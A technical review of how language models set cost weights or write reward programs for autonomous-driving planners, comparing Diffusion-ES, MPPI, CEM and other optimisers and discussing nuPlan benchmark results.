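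$$P = 1 - \prod_a (1 - p_a).$$

If two vehicles each pose a 3% risk, the combined risk is 5.9%, which triggers the last term, though neither vehicle would alone. GPT-4o-mini sets the other six weights and the reference speed, but it cannot change this fixed penalty.

The prompt explains each weight in plain words and gives a few rules of thumb, such as raising the speed weight and lowering the acceleration penalty when the car needs to accelerate hard. It also includes the current settings, a description of the scene and the passenger's request. GPT-4o-mini first restates the aim, then lists all six ratings and the reference speed, and finally describes the change in plain words, and the passenger has to approve the change.

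GPT-4o-mini doesn't write the weights themselves. It rates each term with a whole number from 1 to 10, and a formula converts the ratings:

$$\omega_i = \hat\omega_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}.$$

Here λ is the rating, λ̄ is the mean of all six ratings, and ω̂ is a nominal weight the engineers tuned by hand. The nominal weights run from 0.1 for steering rate to 300 for lane tracking, so a raw value would mean little without knowing the units of each term. A language model can much more easily judge that comfort now deserves a 7 instead of a 5 than choose a raw weight.

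The paper gives the range as 1 to 10, but the printed prompt also allows 0. A collision rating of 0 would remove the penalty on small risks and leave only the fixed penalty on risks above 5%.

### One mean for six weights

Dividing by the mean keeps the total cost at roughly the same size. MPPI needs this because the influence of each simulated drive depends on how much its cost exceeds the lowest cost. As a side effect, only the ratios between ratings matter. Six ratings of 10 give the same weights as six ratings of 1, and raising one rating lowers the other five weights.

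The published ratings for two of the test requests show what this does to the collision weight:

| Term | Nominal weight | "I'm feeling dizzy": rating | Weight | "We are very late, please be quick": rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.2 | 5 | 1.89 | 9 | 4.57 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Steering rate | 0.1 | 7 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Steering angle | 2.0 | 6 | 2.06 | 3 | 1.38 |
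| Lane tracking | 300 | 5 | 257 | 4 | 277 |
| Small collision risks | 100 | 5 | **85.7** | 5 | **115.4** |

GPT-4o-mini rated collision risk at 5 for both passengers. For the dizzy passenger, it raised the three comfort ratings, which brought the mean rating to 5.83. The collision weight therefore fell to 100 × 5 / 5.83, or about 86. For the late passenger, it lowered the comfort ratings, which reduced the mean to 4.33 and raised the collision weight to about 115. As a result, the dizzy passenger got a smaller penalty on small collision risks than the late passenger, although neither had mentioned risk.

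Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so this doesn't mean that the late passenger's car drives more safely. The collision weight is about 45 times the speed weight for the dizzy passenger but only 25 times for the late one, so the late passenger's car accepts more risk to stay close to its target speed. It will also brake harder to avoid a risk, because the collision weight rises from 143 to 500 times the acceleration penalty.

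GPT-4o-mini also doubled the reference speed, from 10 to 20 metres per second, and the formula doesn't rescale that number. If the speed cost grows with the square of the shortfall, as it does in the race car's controller, the incentive to go faster was about six times as strong at the speeds the car reached, while the collision weight rose by only 35%. A simple remedy would be to scale the collision weight separately, so that a request about comfort could not change it.

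Dividing ratings by their shared mean can cancel a requested change, as happened in tests of an earlier system for a wheeled robot. In *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2025) also had GPT-4o-mini rate the cost terms and divided the ratings by their mean. They tested six requests ten times each. Five always worked, but "Be smoother" failed twice. GPT-4o-mini had raised the smoothness ratings, but it had raised the ratings for following the path even more, so the final smoothness weights did not increase.

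### What eight requests changed

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested four pairs of requests in one nuPlan scene, in which the ego vehicle merges into the next lane. For the second request in each pair, GPT-4o-mini was also given the first request and its own answer. Its ratings mostly moved in sensible directions. For example, the collision rating stayed at 5 after "I am running super late, be super fast" and rose to 7 after "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic", while the collision weight rose from 107 to 135.

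The driving changed much less. These are the results for six of the requests:

| Request | Reference speed (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) | Steering rate (rad/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 10 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 10 | 3.50 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| "Be conservative." | 10 | 3.14 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| "But don't be too slow." | 10 | 3.26 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
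| "I am running late." | 15 | 3.53 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 20 | 3.52 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The reference speed for the very late passenger was double that for the dizzy one, but the average speed was only 6% higher. The merge took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds whatever the passenger asked for. The team attributes this to the surrounding traffic, which was identical in every run. That is plausible, but it makes the scene a poor test of requests to hurry, because the car could hardly go any faster.

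The comfort results are worse. The paper's claim that comfort requests lower acceleration and steering rate holds in comparison with "We are very late", but the dizzy passenger's car steered and accelerated more than the car told to drive normally. "Be conservative" produced as much acceleration as the most urgent request. This may be because a slower car has to correct its speed and position more often to fit into a moving gap.

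The differences may also be due to chance, because MPPI samples at random and the paper gives one value per request with no measure of spread. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that a dizzy passenger would get a smoother ride than one who asked for normal driving.

The paper also treats a shorter travelled distance as a sign of a smoother manoeuvre. But in every row of its results, the distance is the average speed multiplied by about 14.8 seconds, presumably the length of the simulation, so it adds no information beyond the speed result.

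### What a fixed list of terms leaves out

A list of numbers can fail in fewer ways than a program. It cannot call a function that doesn't exist or get stuck in a loop, and a few lines of code can check that every value is present and within its range. If the check fails, the controller can keep its old settings. Still, in the race-car tests by Boyle and colleagues, an untrained model with only 1.5 billion parameters gave three answers that the software could not use, while GPT-4o and both fully trained models gave none.

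An answer in the right format can still be wrong. After the race car had backed out of its crash, the language model was supposed to restore normal driving, but it set both the minimum and maximum speeds to 1.5 metres per second. The system's hints include a usual speed of 5 to 7 metres per second and an instruction to keep the maximum above the minimum.

Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the language model even less freedom. In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the model only to classify a request as aggressive, normal or conservative. Apollo, an open-source driving system, then loads a matching set of weights and limits. To build the sets, the team varied the settings in simulation, recorded the resulting lane changes and grouped similar ones. Engineers can test every set before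 a passenger uses it, which they cannot do for every possible reward program.

It is less clear that choosing weights is more reliable than writing code. Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues tested the wheeled robot's language model on both, using six requests for each ability and repeating each request ten times. The model succeeded in 58 of 60 attempts at each. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and the code-writing prompt offered several ready-made terms. Choosing weights was faster, taking 1.2 seconds on average compared with 4.0 for writing a new cost function.

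Setting only weights mainly limits what a passenger can ask for. Weights alone could not express the overtaking instruction given to Diffusion-ES. None of the six Delft weights refers to a particular car or can change the forecast. GPT-4o-mini also doesn't choose the reference path, which determines the lane the car aims for. The weights stay the same until the next call, so a manoeuvre with several stages needs something outside the language model to detect when each stage ends. In one ramp merge, the car collided when it used weights from the start that were meant for the stage after the merge.

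Some ordinary requests also lose part of their meaning. In simulations of a corridor with pedestrians, the wheeled robot's standard cost function for following a path had no term for keeping its distance from them, and a separate constraint prevented collisions. When told "Drive carefully", the robot slowed from 2.5 to 1.4 metres per second and accelerated more gently, but its minimum distance from pedestrians, averaged over ten runs, fell from 22 to 15 centimetres. When told instead to stay at least 1.5 metres away, it kept an average minimum distance of 1.16 metres, presumably using a new distance term that the language model could write.

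## Searching for the trajectory that scores highest

Whether a language model writes reward code or sets weights, the planner has to find a trajectory that scores well. PDM-Closed's 15 candidates include no lane changes, but there are far too many possible trajectories to score them all. In Diffusion-ES, a trajectory has 16 future positions, half a second apart, each with two coordinates and a heading. Trying ten values for each of these 48 numbers would mean scoring $10^{48}$ candidates. The planner therefore has to use the scores of the trajectories it has tried to decide which ones to try next.

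### Why following the gradient fails

When an objective depends on many numbers, engineers usually improve it by following its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each number. Yang and colleagues could not do this because of the way Diffusion-ES scores a trajectory:

1. A tracking controller (a linear-quadratic regulator) converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration commands.
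2. A kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel, calculates where those commands would take it.
3. The other road users move ahead at constant velocity, unless the reward program has changed a forecast.
4. The scoring code applies the base reward and any terms from the reward program to this simulated drive.

Yang and colleagues say this reward has no gradient because of the tracking controller and the rules of thumb that detect traffic violations. With the violation rules, for example, a trajectory that hits a parked car usually still crashes and gets the same score after being moved ten centimetres sideways. The gradient there is zero, so it can't be used to decide which way to move the trajectory. Moving it a little further avoids the crash, and the score jumps.

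These jumps can be very sharp. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined a scene in which the car had to stop, using a benchmark that scores driving similarly to nuPlan. The high-scoring region was only 30 centimetres wide, and moving the requested endpoint 5 centimetres sideways changed the score from 100 to 0.

Conditions in a reward program cause this problem only when they depend on the candidate trajectory, such as whether it crashes or which lane it ends in. A line such as `if vehicle.is_stopped()` runs between planning steps and has the same result for every candidate, so it only determines which reward terms apply.

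One workaround is to train a network to predict the reward and follow the network's gradient instead. Yang and colleagues point out that this is difficult with nuPlan because its recordings contain no serious traffic violations, so the network would have no examples of the outcomes that are most important to predict.

### The Diffusion-ES algorithm

Diffusion-ES needs only the scores. "ES" stands for evolutionary strategies, which improve a population of candidates by copying the good ones and varying the copies. Yang and colleagues used a diffusion model to create the initial candidates and to vary them. They believed they were the first to combine the two techniques. *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) describes later work by other groups that applied the combination to images and video.

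They trained the diffusion model on 1% of nuPlan's training data, using only the recorded car's own trajectories. Training adds noise to a trajectory x according to

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is random noise and ᾱ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t rises from 1 to 100. If ᾱ is 0.96, for example, the result is 0.98 times the original trajectory plus 0.2 times the noise. The network learns to estimate the noise, and generating a trajectory from pure noise takes it 100 steps.

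At each planning step, the search works as follows:

1. Generate 128 trajectories from pure noise. The model doesn't look at the scene, so the planner can reuse the same starting set each time. It can also add good trajectories from the previous planning step.
2. Score every trajectory with the full reward.
3. Draw 128 trajectories from this population, with repeats allowed. The probability of drawing trajectory i is

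$$q(x_i) = \frac{\exp(\tau R(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\tau R(x_j))}.$$

4. Add a few steps of noise to each trajectory drawn, using the first formula.
5. Remove the same number of steps of noise with the network. This gives 128 new trajectories.
6. Repeat from step 2 for 20 rounds, reducing the noise from five steps to one, then return the highest-scoring trajectory in the last population.

In the selection formula, τ is a number that controls how strongly the draw favours high rewards, not a trajectory as in the earlier formulas. Suppose a population has only three trajectories, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. With τ = 5, the exponentials are exp(4.5) = 90.0, exp(3.5) = 33.1 and exp(1) = 2.7, which add up to 125.8. Dividing each by the total gives the middle column of this table:

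| Reward | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 5 | Probability, τ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In 100 draws with τ = 5, the search would copy the best trajectory about 72 times, the second about 26 times and the worst about twice. The copies are useful because each one then receives different noise. The second trajectory is worth copying because it may be a slightly mistimed lane change that could overtake the leader after a small adjustment. With τ = 50, the search would drop the second trajectory immediately. With τ = 1, it would use a fifth of its draws on the worst trajectory.

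Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, because it cancels in the division, but multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying τ by ten. If a language model writes a program that adds a very large term for reaching a lane, the search can therefore settle on one family of trajectories after a single round. The Delft planner avoids a similar problem by dividing the language model's ratings by their mean. In Diffusion-ES, the engineers who write a call such as `follow_lane` have to keep its reward to a sensible size.

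### Adding a little noise and taking it off again

Simpler evolutionary methods vary a candidate by adding random noise without removing it afterwards, which works badly for trajectories. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, so its planned positions are 5 metres apart, and the noise moves them alternately half a metre to the left and right. Following that zigzag would take a sideways acceleration of about 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Nearly all such candidates would score badly, so they would do little to guide the search.

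Denoising removes the zigzag because nobody in the training data drove that way. The network moves the noisy positions to a nearby trajectory that resembles recorded driving, perhaps one that changes lane slightly later or brakes a little harder. A car could follow this trajectory, but the network receives no information about the road ahead, so it may return a smooth turn into a wall, which only the reward can rule out.

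The amount of noise determines how far a copy can move. Five steps allow larger changes early in the search, and one step allows fine adjustments at the end. Using so few steps also saves computation. The search averages three denoising steps per round, or about 60 over 20 rounds. Regenerating the population from pure noise would take 100 steps per round, or 2,000 in total, and would lose whatever made the selected trajectories good.

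Even so, the full search took 5.85 seconds per planning step on average. The simulator pauses while the planner runs, but a real car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover almost 60 metres in that time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a reduced version with a ten-step diffusion model, 32 trajectories and two rounds. It took 0.50 seconds per step, and its nuPlan score fell only from 92 to 91.

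The reduced version scores 96 simulated drives per planning step, counting the final selection, compared with 2,688 for the full version. It does 96% less search but loses one point, which suggests that nuPlan's ordinary scenes need very little search. PDM-Closed also reaches 92 on them with one round of 15 candidates. The one-point drop therefore doesn't show whether the reduced version could still weave across several lanes of dense traffic, where good trajectories are much rarer.

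Yang and colleagues suggest that faster diffusion sampling could reduce the computation further, but it may help the full version less than they expect. They measured 1.11 seconds for diffusion without search. If that is the time for 100 denoising steps, denoising takes at most about 1.8 seconds of the full search, and most of the other four seconds presumably goes into simulating and scoring.

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) misreports these results. It lists Diffusion-ES with a score of 92 in 0.5 seconds "w/ LLM" and 50 without one. In the original paper, the 0.5-second version scores 91 and the 50 belongs to a separate diffusion policy that drives without searching, and neither uses a language model.

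### The cross-entropy method, MPPI and gradient guidance

Three other optimisers are common in this field. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best few and fits the distribution to them,

$$\mu \leftarrow \text{mean}(\text{best}), \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \text{standard deviation}(\text{best}),$$

then samples again. Over several rounds, the distribution moves towards good candidates and usually narrows.

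MPPI, the method in the Delft planner, weights each sampled control sequence by its cost S. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues give the weight as

$$w_k = \frac{1}{\eta}\exp\!\left(-\frac{S_k-\rho}{\beta}\right),$$

where ρ is the lowest cost in the batch, β controls how strongly low costs count, and η makes the weights add up to 1. This is the selection rule of Diffusion-ES with a cost in place of a reward and 1/β in place of τ. The difference is in the next step. MPPI averages the sampled sequences, whereas Diffusion-ES copies whole trajectories. If half the good samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may hit it. CEM's single bell curve has the same weakness, but a population of separate trajectories can keep both options until one wins.

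Reward-gradient guidance also uses a diffusion model, but it pushes the trajectory towards a higher reward at every denoising step. The reward must be differentiable, and its gradient must be meaningful even for trajectories that are still very noisy.

To include gradient guidance in a comparison, Yang and colleagues made up a simpler task whose reward does have a gradient. The car had to follow its lane at a target speed, and the reward penalised sideways deviation and speed error. They tested one scene of each of nuPlan's 14 types and reported the average errors:

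| Average error | Diffusion-ES | Gradient guidance | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane | **0.61** | 1.22 | 2.34 | 3.29 |
| Difference from target speed | **0.79** | 0.96 | 2.05 | 2.74 |

Diffusion-ES had half the lane error of gradient guidance on a task where the reward was differentiable, as guidance requires. Yang and colleagues suspect that the reward's gradient was a poor guide for partly denoised trajectories. This is plausible, because when the positions are mostly noise, their distance from the lane is mostly noise too. Diffusion-ES also had 18% lower speed error, but this smaller advantage may not be reliable, because the comparison used 14 scenes and included no measure of spread.

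The large errors of CEM and MPPI are weaker evidence against those methods, because only the two diffusion-based methods had learned from recorded driving what a trajectory looks like. The comparison therefore measures how much that training helps as well as how well each method searches.

CEM does much better with a good starting point. In TOAD, Xu and colleagues start it from the trajectory that an existing planner has chosen, and search over accelerations and turning rates instead of positions. A bicycle model converts these controls into a trajectory, so every candidate is smooth and physically possible without any denoising. Each round samples 64 candidates and keeps the best eight, and for most planners five rounds are enough. CEM maximises

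$$J(u) = S(u) - \lambda_a \lVert u - u_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 - \lambda_c C_{\text{comfort}}(u),$$

where u is the sequence of controls, S is the learned scorer's rating of the resulting trajectory, and C penalises movements beyond fixed comfort limits. The middle term keeps the search close to the planner's original choice.

Xu and colleagues also compared optimisers using the same starting trajectory, scorer and controls. The planner scored 54.6 on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark based on recorded drives. CEM added 1.7 points, gradient ascent 0.5 and MPPI nothing. Gradient ascent got stuck in local optima and added about 100 milliseconds, compared with 1.9 for CEM. The comparison disadvantages MPPI, which made only one update while CEM made five.

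CEM beat a gradient method in this test but lost to one in the lane-following test. The results most likely differ because Xu and colleagues gave CEM a realistic starting trajectory and physically possible controls. These may matter more than the rule for choosing the next candidates.

### What the generator should know about the scene

The diffusion model does not take the map or the surrounding traffic as inputs, although it could. As a result, many of the 128 starting trajectories are useless in the current scene, for example because they turn where there is no road. A model given these inputs would propose trajectories that fit the scene, and the search would need fewer rounds.

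The disadvantage is that a scene-conditioned model learns how people usually drove in each kind of scene. In dense traffic, drivers rarely weave across three lanes, so the model gives that trajectory a low probability there. Even if the trajectory scores well and the selection step copies it, denoising pulls the copies back towards ordinary driving. An unconditioned model learns from examples of lane changes, hard braking and acceleration in many places without linking them to particular scenes, so it can generate those movements anywhere, and the reward is used to judge whether they suit the present scene.

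Yang and colleagues tested both versions on their instruction-following tasks, and the conditioned model did significantly worse. They describe a continuum in how much scene information the model receives. At one end, it receives all of it and drives without any search, which is fast but limited to familiar behaviour. Giving it less information makes the search slower but allows new combinations of scene and movement. Zheng and colleagues report a related problem. Planners that learn from nuPlan tend not to make large sideways movements, because most of the recordings show straight driving.

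However, a conditioned model can produce trajectories other than the one the human driver chose. In *Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) trained a network to compress a trajectory into three tokens, each a code with eight possible values, and to turn the tokens back into a trajectory that fits the scene. The planner tries all eight values for the first token, decodes each into a complete trajectory, and keeps the value whose trajectory scores highest. It then does the same for the second token and the third. The whole search takes 24 decodings, compared with 512 to try every combination.

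This works only if the first token describes the overall manoeuvre and the later ones refine it. Lao Beyer and Karaman therefore randomly dropped the last tokens during training, so the network had to rely on the earlier ones. When they trained without this step, the search's average error in reproducing recorded trajectories rose from 0.51 to 1.15.

They then tested an objective that rewarded turning left and penalised very tight curves but ignored roads and obstacles. The planner turned left in 90% of the 234 scenes where the driver had gone straight but could legally have turned left, and in only one of the 42 scenes where no left turn was available. The conditioned network supplied the information about the road that the objective lacked, although a wider search found more ways to score well while driving badly.

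In Diffusion-ES, the same objective would probably send the car off the road, because the generator is not given the road layout. Conditioning therefore protects against an incomplete reward but makes unusual requests harder to carry out. Left turns at junctions are common in driving data, so these results do not contradict Yang and colleagues' finding about rarer manoeuvres. When a language model writes the reward, whether to condition the generator depends partly on how far the engineers trust the base reward to cover what the language model leaves out.

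### Newer planners and language-written rewards

Lao Beyer and Karaman wrote their objectives by hand, but their method could use a reward program because it needs only a way to compare finished trajectories. The comparison can rank several goals instead of using a single number. In one test, the planner first minimised the number of missing or extra lane changes and used distance from the lane centre only to break ties. It made the requested single lane change in 99% of 208 scenes. A language model that wrote ranked goals like these would not have to choose weights, a common source of trouble when language models set cost terms.

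The method is also fast, producing about 115 trajectories per second on one graphics card. On nuPlan with replayed traffic, it scored 86.7, while PDM-Closed scored 91.2 on the same scenes.

Zheng and colleagues returned to gradient guidance. Their Diffusion Planner generates the ego vehicle's trajectory together with forecasts for the ten nearest vehicles, so it does not have to assume that everyone keeps a constant speed. A plan takes about 0.04 seconds. To change the driving style, engineers write an energy function E, which works like a cost, and the planner changes each denoising direction to

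$$\nabla_{x_t}\log q_t(x_t) - \nabla_{x_t}\,E\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,C)\big).$$

The first term is the model's usual direction towards realistic driving in scene C, and the second pushes towards lower energy. The energy function takes μ, the network's current estimate of the finished trajectory, rather than the noisy trajectory. This addresses the weakness that Yang and colleagues suspected in their gradient baseline, although early estimates can still be poor.

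Zheng and colleagues wrote energy functions for target speed, comfort, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and showed that engineers can combine them without retraining. In one scene, guidance with only the collision energy made the car leave the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. With the road energy added, the car avoided the vehicle and stayed on the road. These demonstrations cover individual scenes and don't show how often guidance works.

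A language model would have to write energy functions with a usable gradient, as GPT-4 did for CTG++. Zheng and colleagues also recommend energies that act only when something is wrong, such as when a collision is close, and that push with about the same strength in different situations. They suggest controlling speed by guiding the length of the trajectory instead of the speed itself. These rules are more demanding than those GPT-4 has to follow in Diffusion-ES.

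The comfort energy formula printed in the paper is positive when jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, is below the limit and zero when it is above. Minimising it would therefore encourage jerky driving. The accompanying text describes the correct rule and the example shows smoother driving, so the code presumably differs from the printed formula.

No language model took part in this work, and Zhong and colleagues used CTG++ to simulate traffic, not to control an automated car.

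A reward program would be easier to add to TOAD, because CEM needs no gradient. The planner could use the score from a simulated drive instead of the learned scorer, or alongside it. The term that keeps the search near the original trajectory would be an obstacle. If that trajectory stays in its lane, a requested lane change starts with a penalty, and few samples will reach the other lane.

When Xu and colleagues removed that term, two planners' scores fell by 4.5 and 4.1 points, because the learned scorer is less reliable far from the original trajectory. A programmed reward that calculates collisions from positions and a map doesn't depend on training examples in this way, so it might stay reliable in a wider search, but Xu and colleagues tested only learned scorers.

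Rao and colleagues made the search more cautious. DriveTTO looks for better endpoints near those an existing planner has proposed. It records the score where the finished trajectory ends, which may differ from the requested endpoint. In the full version, learned scorers from two planners compare the final candidates with the current best trajectory, and a blend of two candidates can replace that trajectory only if both scorers predict an improvement. This reduced the share of test scenes with a score of zero from 1.63% to 1.13%.

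That rule could stop the car from following a passenger's instruction. Both scorers learned to rate ordinary driving, where making progress raises a trajectory's score. If a passenger asked the car to slow down and let someone past, the scorers might reject every trajectory that did so. A version that follows instructions would need to account for the request when comparing trajectories and use the learned scorers mainly as a safety check. Rao and colleagues did not test language requests.

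Some developers avoid searching on the road. In *DriveAnchor*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) improved a planner during training using a collision check that has no gradient. They shifted the planner's trajectories towards and away from similar recorded ones, checked which direction made collisions happen later, and trained the network to move that way. In tests on 10,000 scenes, the share of the planner's candidate trajectories that hit a fixed obstacle or road edge within the shorter of two planning horizons fell from 27.2% to 2.9%.

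The finished planner takes 2.06 milliseconds per scene on NVIDIA's Drive Orin, a computer for cars. A language model could in principle also write the reward for this kind of training, though Yan and colleagues used only the collision check.

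## What the tests on unfamiliar driving tasks show

nuPlan's ordinary scenes need so little search that they cannot separate Diffusion-ES from PDM-Closed. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested their planner on eight manoeuvres, most of which go well beyond following a lane. In the hardest, the car has to weave across several lanes of dense traffic into one particular gap. They say that for most of the tasks, nuPlan contains no example of the requested behaviour.

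### Eight instructions, ten runs each

Each task starts from a recorded nuPlan scene and has one instruction and one rule for success. The longer instructions are shortened here. An unprotected turn is one where no traffic light holds back conflicting traffic.

| Task | Instruction | Success rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | "Change lanes to the left" | The ego vehicle reaches the left lane |
| Unprotected left turn | Yield to oncoming car 18 if it is within 20 metres, otherwise expect it to slow | The ego vehicle turns before car 18 arrives, or car 18 passes freely |
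| Unprotected right turn | "Change to lane 33" | The ego vehicle completes the turn |
| Overtaking | Expect car 21 to slow, move right, move left once ahead of car 4 | The ego vehicle is ahead of car 4 in the same lane |
| Extended overtaking | Move two lanes left, then move right if ever ahead of car 3 | The ego vehicle is ahead of the target car in the same lane |
| Yielding | Slow down, move left, move right once car 8 is ahead | The ego vehicle is behind car 8 |
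| Cutting in | Slow down, expect car 2 to slow, move two lanes left | The ego vehicle is in front of car 2 in the same lane |
| Lane weaving | Move left once ahead of car 12, slow down a lot and move left, move left again once car 9 is a few metres ahead | The ego vehicle reaches the target gap |

Yang and colleagues ran every task with ten random seeds. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the other cars, and the team added noise to its parameters at irregular intervals, which could make a car suddenly leave a shorter gap. A planner therefore could not rely on one well-timed trajectory. In the left-turn task, the noise sometimes left no safe way to turn.

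They compared Diffusion-ES with three other planners, and all four optimised the same generated reward:

- PDM-Closed, with the generated reward in place of its usual scoring rule
- PDM-Closed-Multilane, whose proposals reach further to each side, so that it can change lanes
- Diffusion-ES with a diffusion model that takes the scene as input

Diffusion-ES did best. The multi-lane planner did much better than the original PDM-Closed but was weaker than Diffusion-ES on four of the eight tasks. The scene-conditioned version did significantly worse than the unconditioned one. Yang and colleagues give the individual success rates only in a chart.

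The gap to the original PDM-Closed is weak evidence about the value of search, because six of the tasks need a lane change and none of its proposals contains one. The multi-lane planner is a fairer comparison. It scores a fixed set of hand-designed proposals once, and on the other four tasks it apparently did no worse than a search that can refine its candidates for 20 rounds. For those tasks, a suitable reward and some sensible proposals were enough. This also counts in favour of generated rewards, because a program written for one planner can work in another.

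With ten runs per task, small differences between planners are unreliable. Two equally good planners would show a gap at least as large as nine successes to six about 30% of the time.

### What the eight tasks measure

Every planner received the same program for a given task, so the experiment compares optimisers and does not measure how often GPT-4 writes the right program for a new instruction. GPT-4 generated one reward per task, and the ten seeds repeated only the driving. Yang and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4 got all eight programs right at the first attempt, but even if it did, a true error rate of 30% would still be plausible.

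The instructions were also close to the prompt's 24 worked examples:

| Part of a test instruction | Closest example in the prompt | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| "Change to lane 33" | "Change to lane 1" | The lane number |
| "If car 18 is within 20 meters yield to it" | "If car 17 is within 20 meters yield to it" | The car number, and a second sentence beginning "Otherwise" |
| "Slow down and change lanes to the left" | "Slow down and change lanes to the right" | The direction, and a later move back |
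| "Change two lanes to the left" | "Change to the left lane" | The number of lanes |
| "ahead of you by a few meters" | "ahead of you by 10 meters" | A vague distance |

The driving in these tests was much less familiar than the language. GPT-4 mostly had to combine familiar pieces in the right order, although "two lanes" appears in two test instructions and in none of the examples, and GPT-4 had to choose a number for "a few meters".

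The speaker had also seen the scene and supplied the plan, including which car to pass and which drivers would make room. Predicting that drivers will make room is fairly safe in this simulator, because an IDM car brakes for whatever pulls in ahead of it, but a real driver might close the gap.

Under the stated rules, success depends only on where the ego vehicle ends up or which vehicle goes first, not on collisions or comfort. A car that clipped another while weaving would still succeed if it reached the gap. The base reward discourages such a collision, but Yang and colleagues report no collision rate for these tasks.

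The tests also lack a baseline that drove the scenes without the instruction. This hardly matters for lane weaving, since a planner is very unlikely to end up in that gap by accident. It matters more for the left turn, where success means either going before car 18 or letting it pass, because a competent planner would often do one of these anyway.

### Why a planner that stays in its lane can top nuPlan

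Diffusion-ES and PDM-Closed both scored 92 in IDM traffic on Val14, nuPlan's standard test set, which has 1,118 scenes of 14 types. The test set's scoring rule explains why a planner that cannot change lanes could hold the record.

Suppose the ego vehicle stays behind a slow car for a whole scene and covers only 80% of the distance that the human driver covered. If everything else is perfect, it scores

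$$\frac{5 + 5 \times 0.8 + 4 + 2}{16} = 0.94.$$

Overtaking could recover at most the missing 0.06. A crash would reduce the score to zero, so overtaking lowers the average if it causes a crash more than about 6% of the time. Each scene also lasts only 15 seconds, so a blocked lane is unlikely to reduce progress much.

PDM-Closed also benefits from selecting trajectories with a close copy of nuPlan's metric, but this seems to explain only a small part of its success. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes a simple planner that generates a grid of candidate trajectories along the route and compares them using its own criteria. This planner scored 90.0 on Val14 with replayed traffic, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed.

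Lane changes matter more on harder scenes. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed into a planner called RAD. RAD repeats its route search at every step and adds proposals in neighbouring lanes, including oncoming lanes. It also uses a library of recorded trajectories. When something blocks the way, it relaxes the penalties for leaving the road area or driving in the wrong direction. The researchers report the best results of any rule-based planner on two harder test sets, Test14-hard and interPlan, and conclude that many scenes labelled "hard" only require better lane changing.

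### nuPlan standings in 2025 and 2026

A nuPlan score means little unless the reader knows the test set and the type of traffic. Test14-hard is a particularly unfair test of PDM-Closed because the test's creators chose scenes on which that planner did badly.

Most of the Val14 and interPlan scores below come from a comparison in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). The Test14-hard scores for PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner come from *ExecDiffuser* (2026), and *MISTY* (2026) adds a planner with high scores on that set. "Refined" means that a rule-based step improves the learned planner's trajectories or selects among them.

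| Planner | Val14, replayed | Val14, IDM | Test14-hard, replayed | Test14-hard, IDM | interPlan, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 75.19 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion-ES | – | 92 | – | – | – |
| Grid planner with its own costs | 90.0 | – | – | 79.3 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.38 | 75.99 | 69.22 | 24.71 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | 94.26 | 92.90 | – | – | – |
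| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – | – |
| GIGAFLOW | – | 93.8 | – | – | – |
| FlowDrive, refined | 94.81 | 92.96 | – | – | 44.05 |
| MISTY, refined | – | – | 80.32 | 82.21 | – |
| Mosaic | **95.56** | **94.18** | – | – | **54.10** |

The PDM-Closed figures are reliable because a rerun in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) gave 92.84 and 92.13. The *CaRL* row shows the scores from the paper's main comparison.

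Mosaic takes one trajectory from PDM-Closed and one from the refined version of FlowDrive, a learned planner. It rejects any trajectory that fails a collision check, then chooses from the rest using a scoring rule similar to nuPlan's. Each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions, while Mosaic had 16. Much of the gain came from giving the scoring rule better candidates, as with the multi-lane planner in the instruction tests.

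Val14 has little room left for improvement. A replay of the human driver's own trajectory scores 93.53 with replayed traffic, and several planners now score higher. The same trajectory scores 80.32 in IDM traffic, because the other cars no longer move as they did when the human was reacting to them. Differences of a point or two near the top probably reflect fit to the scoring rule and the simulator more than driving skill.

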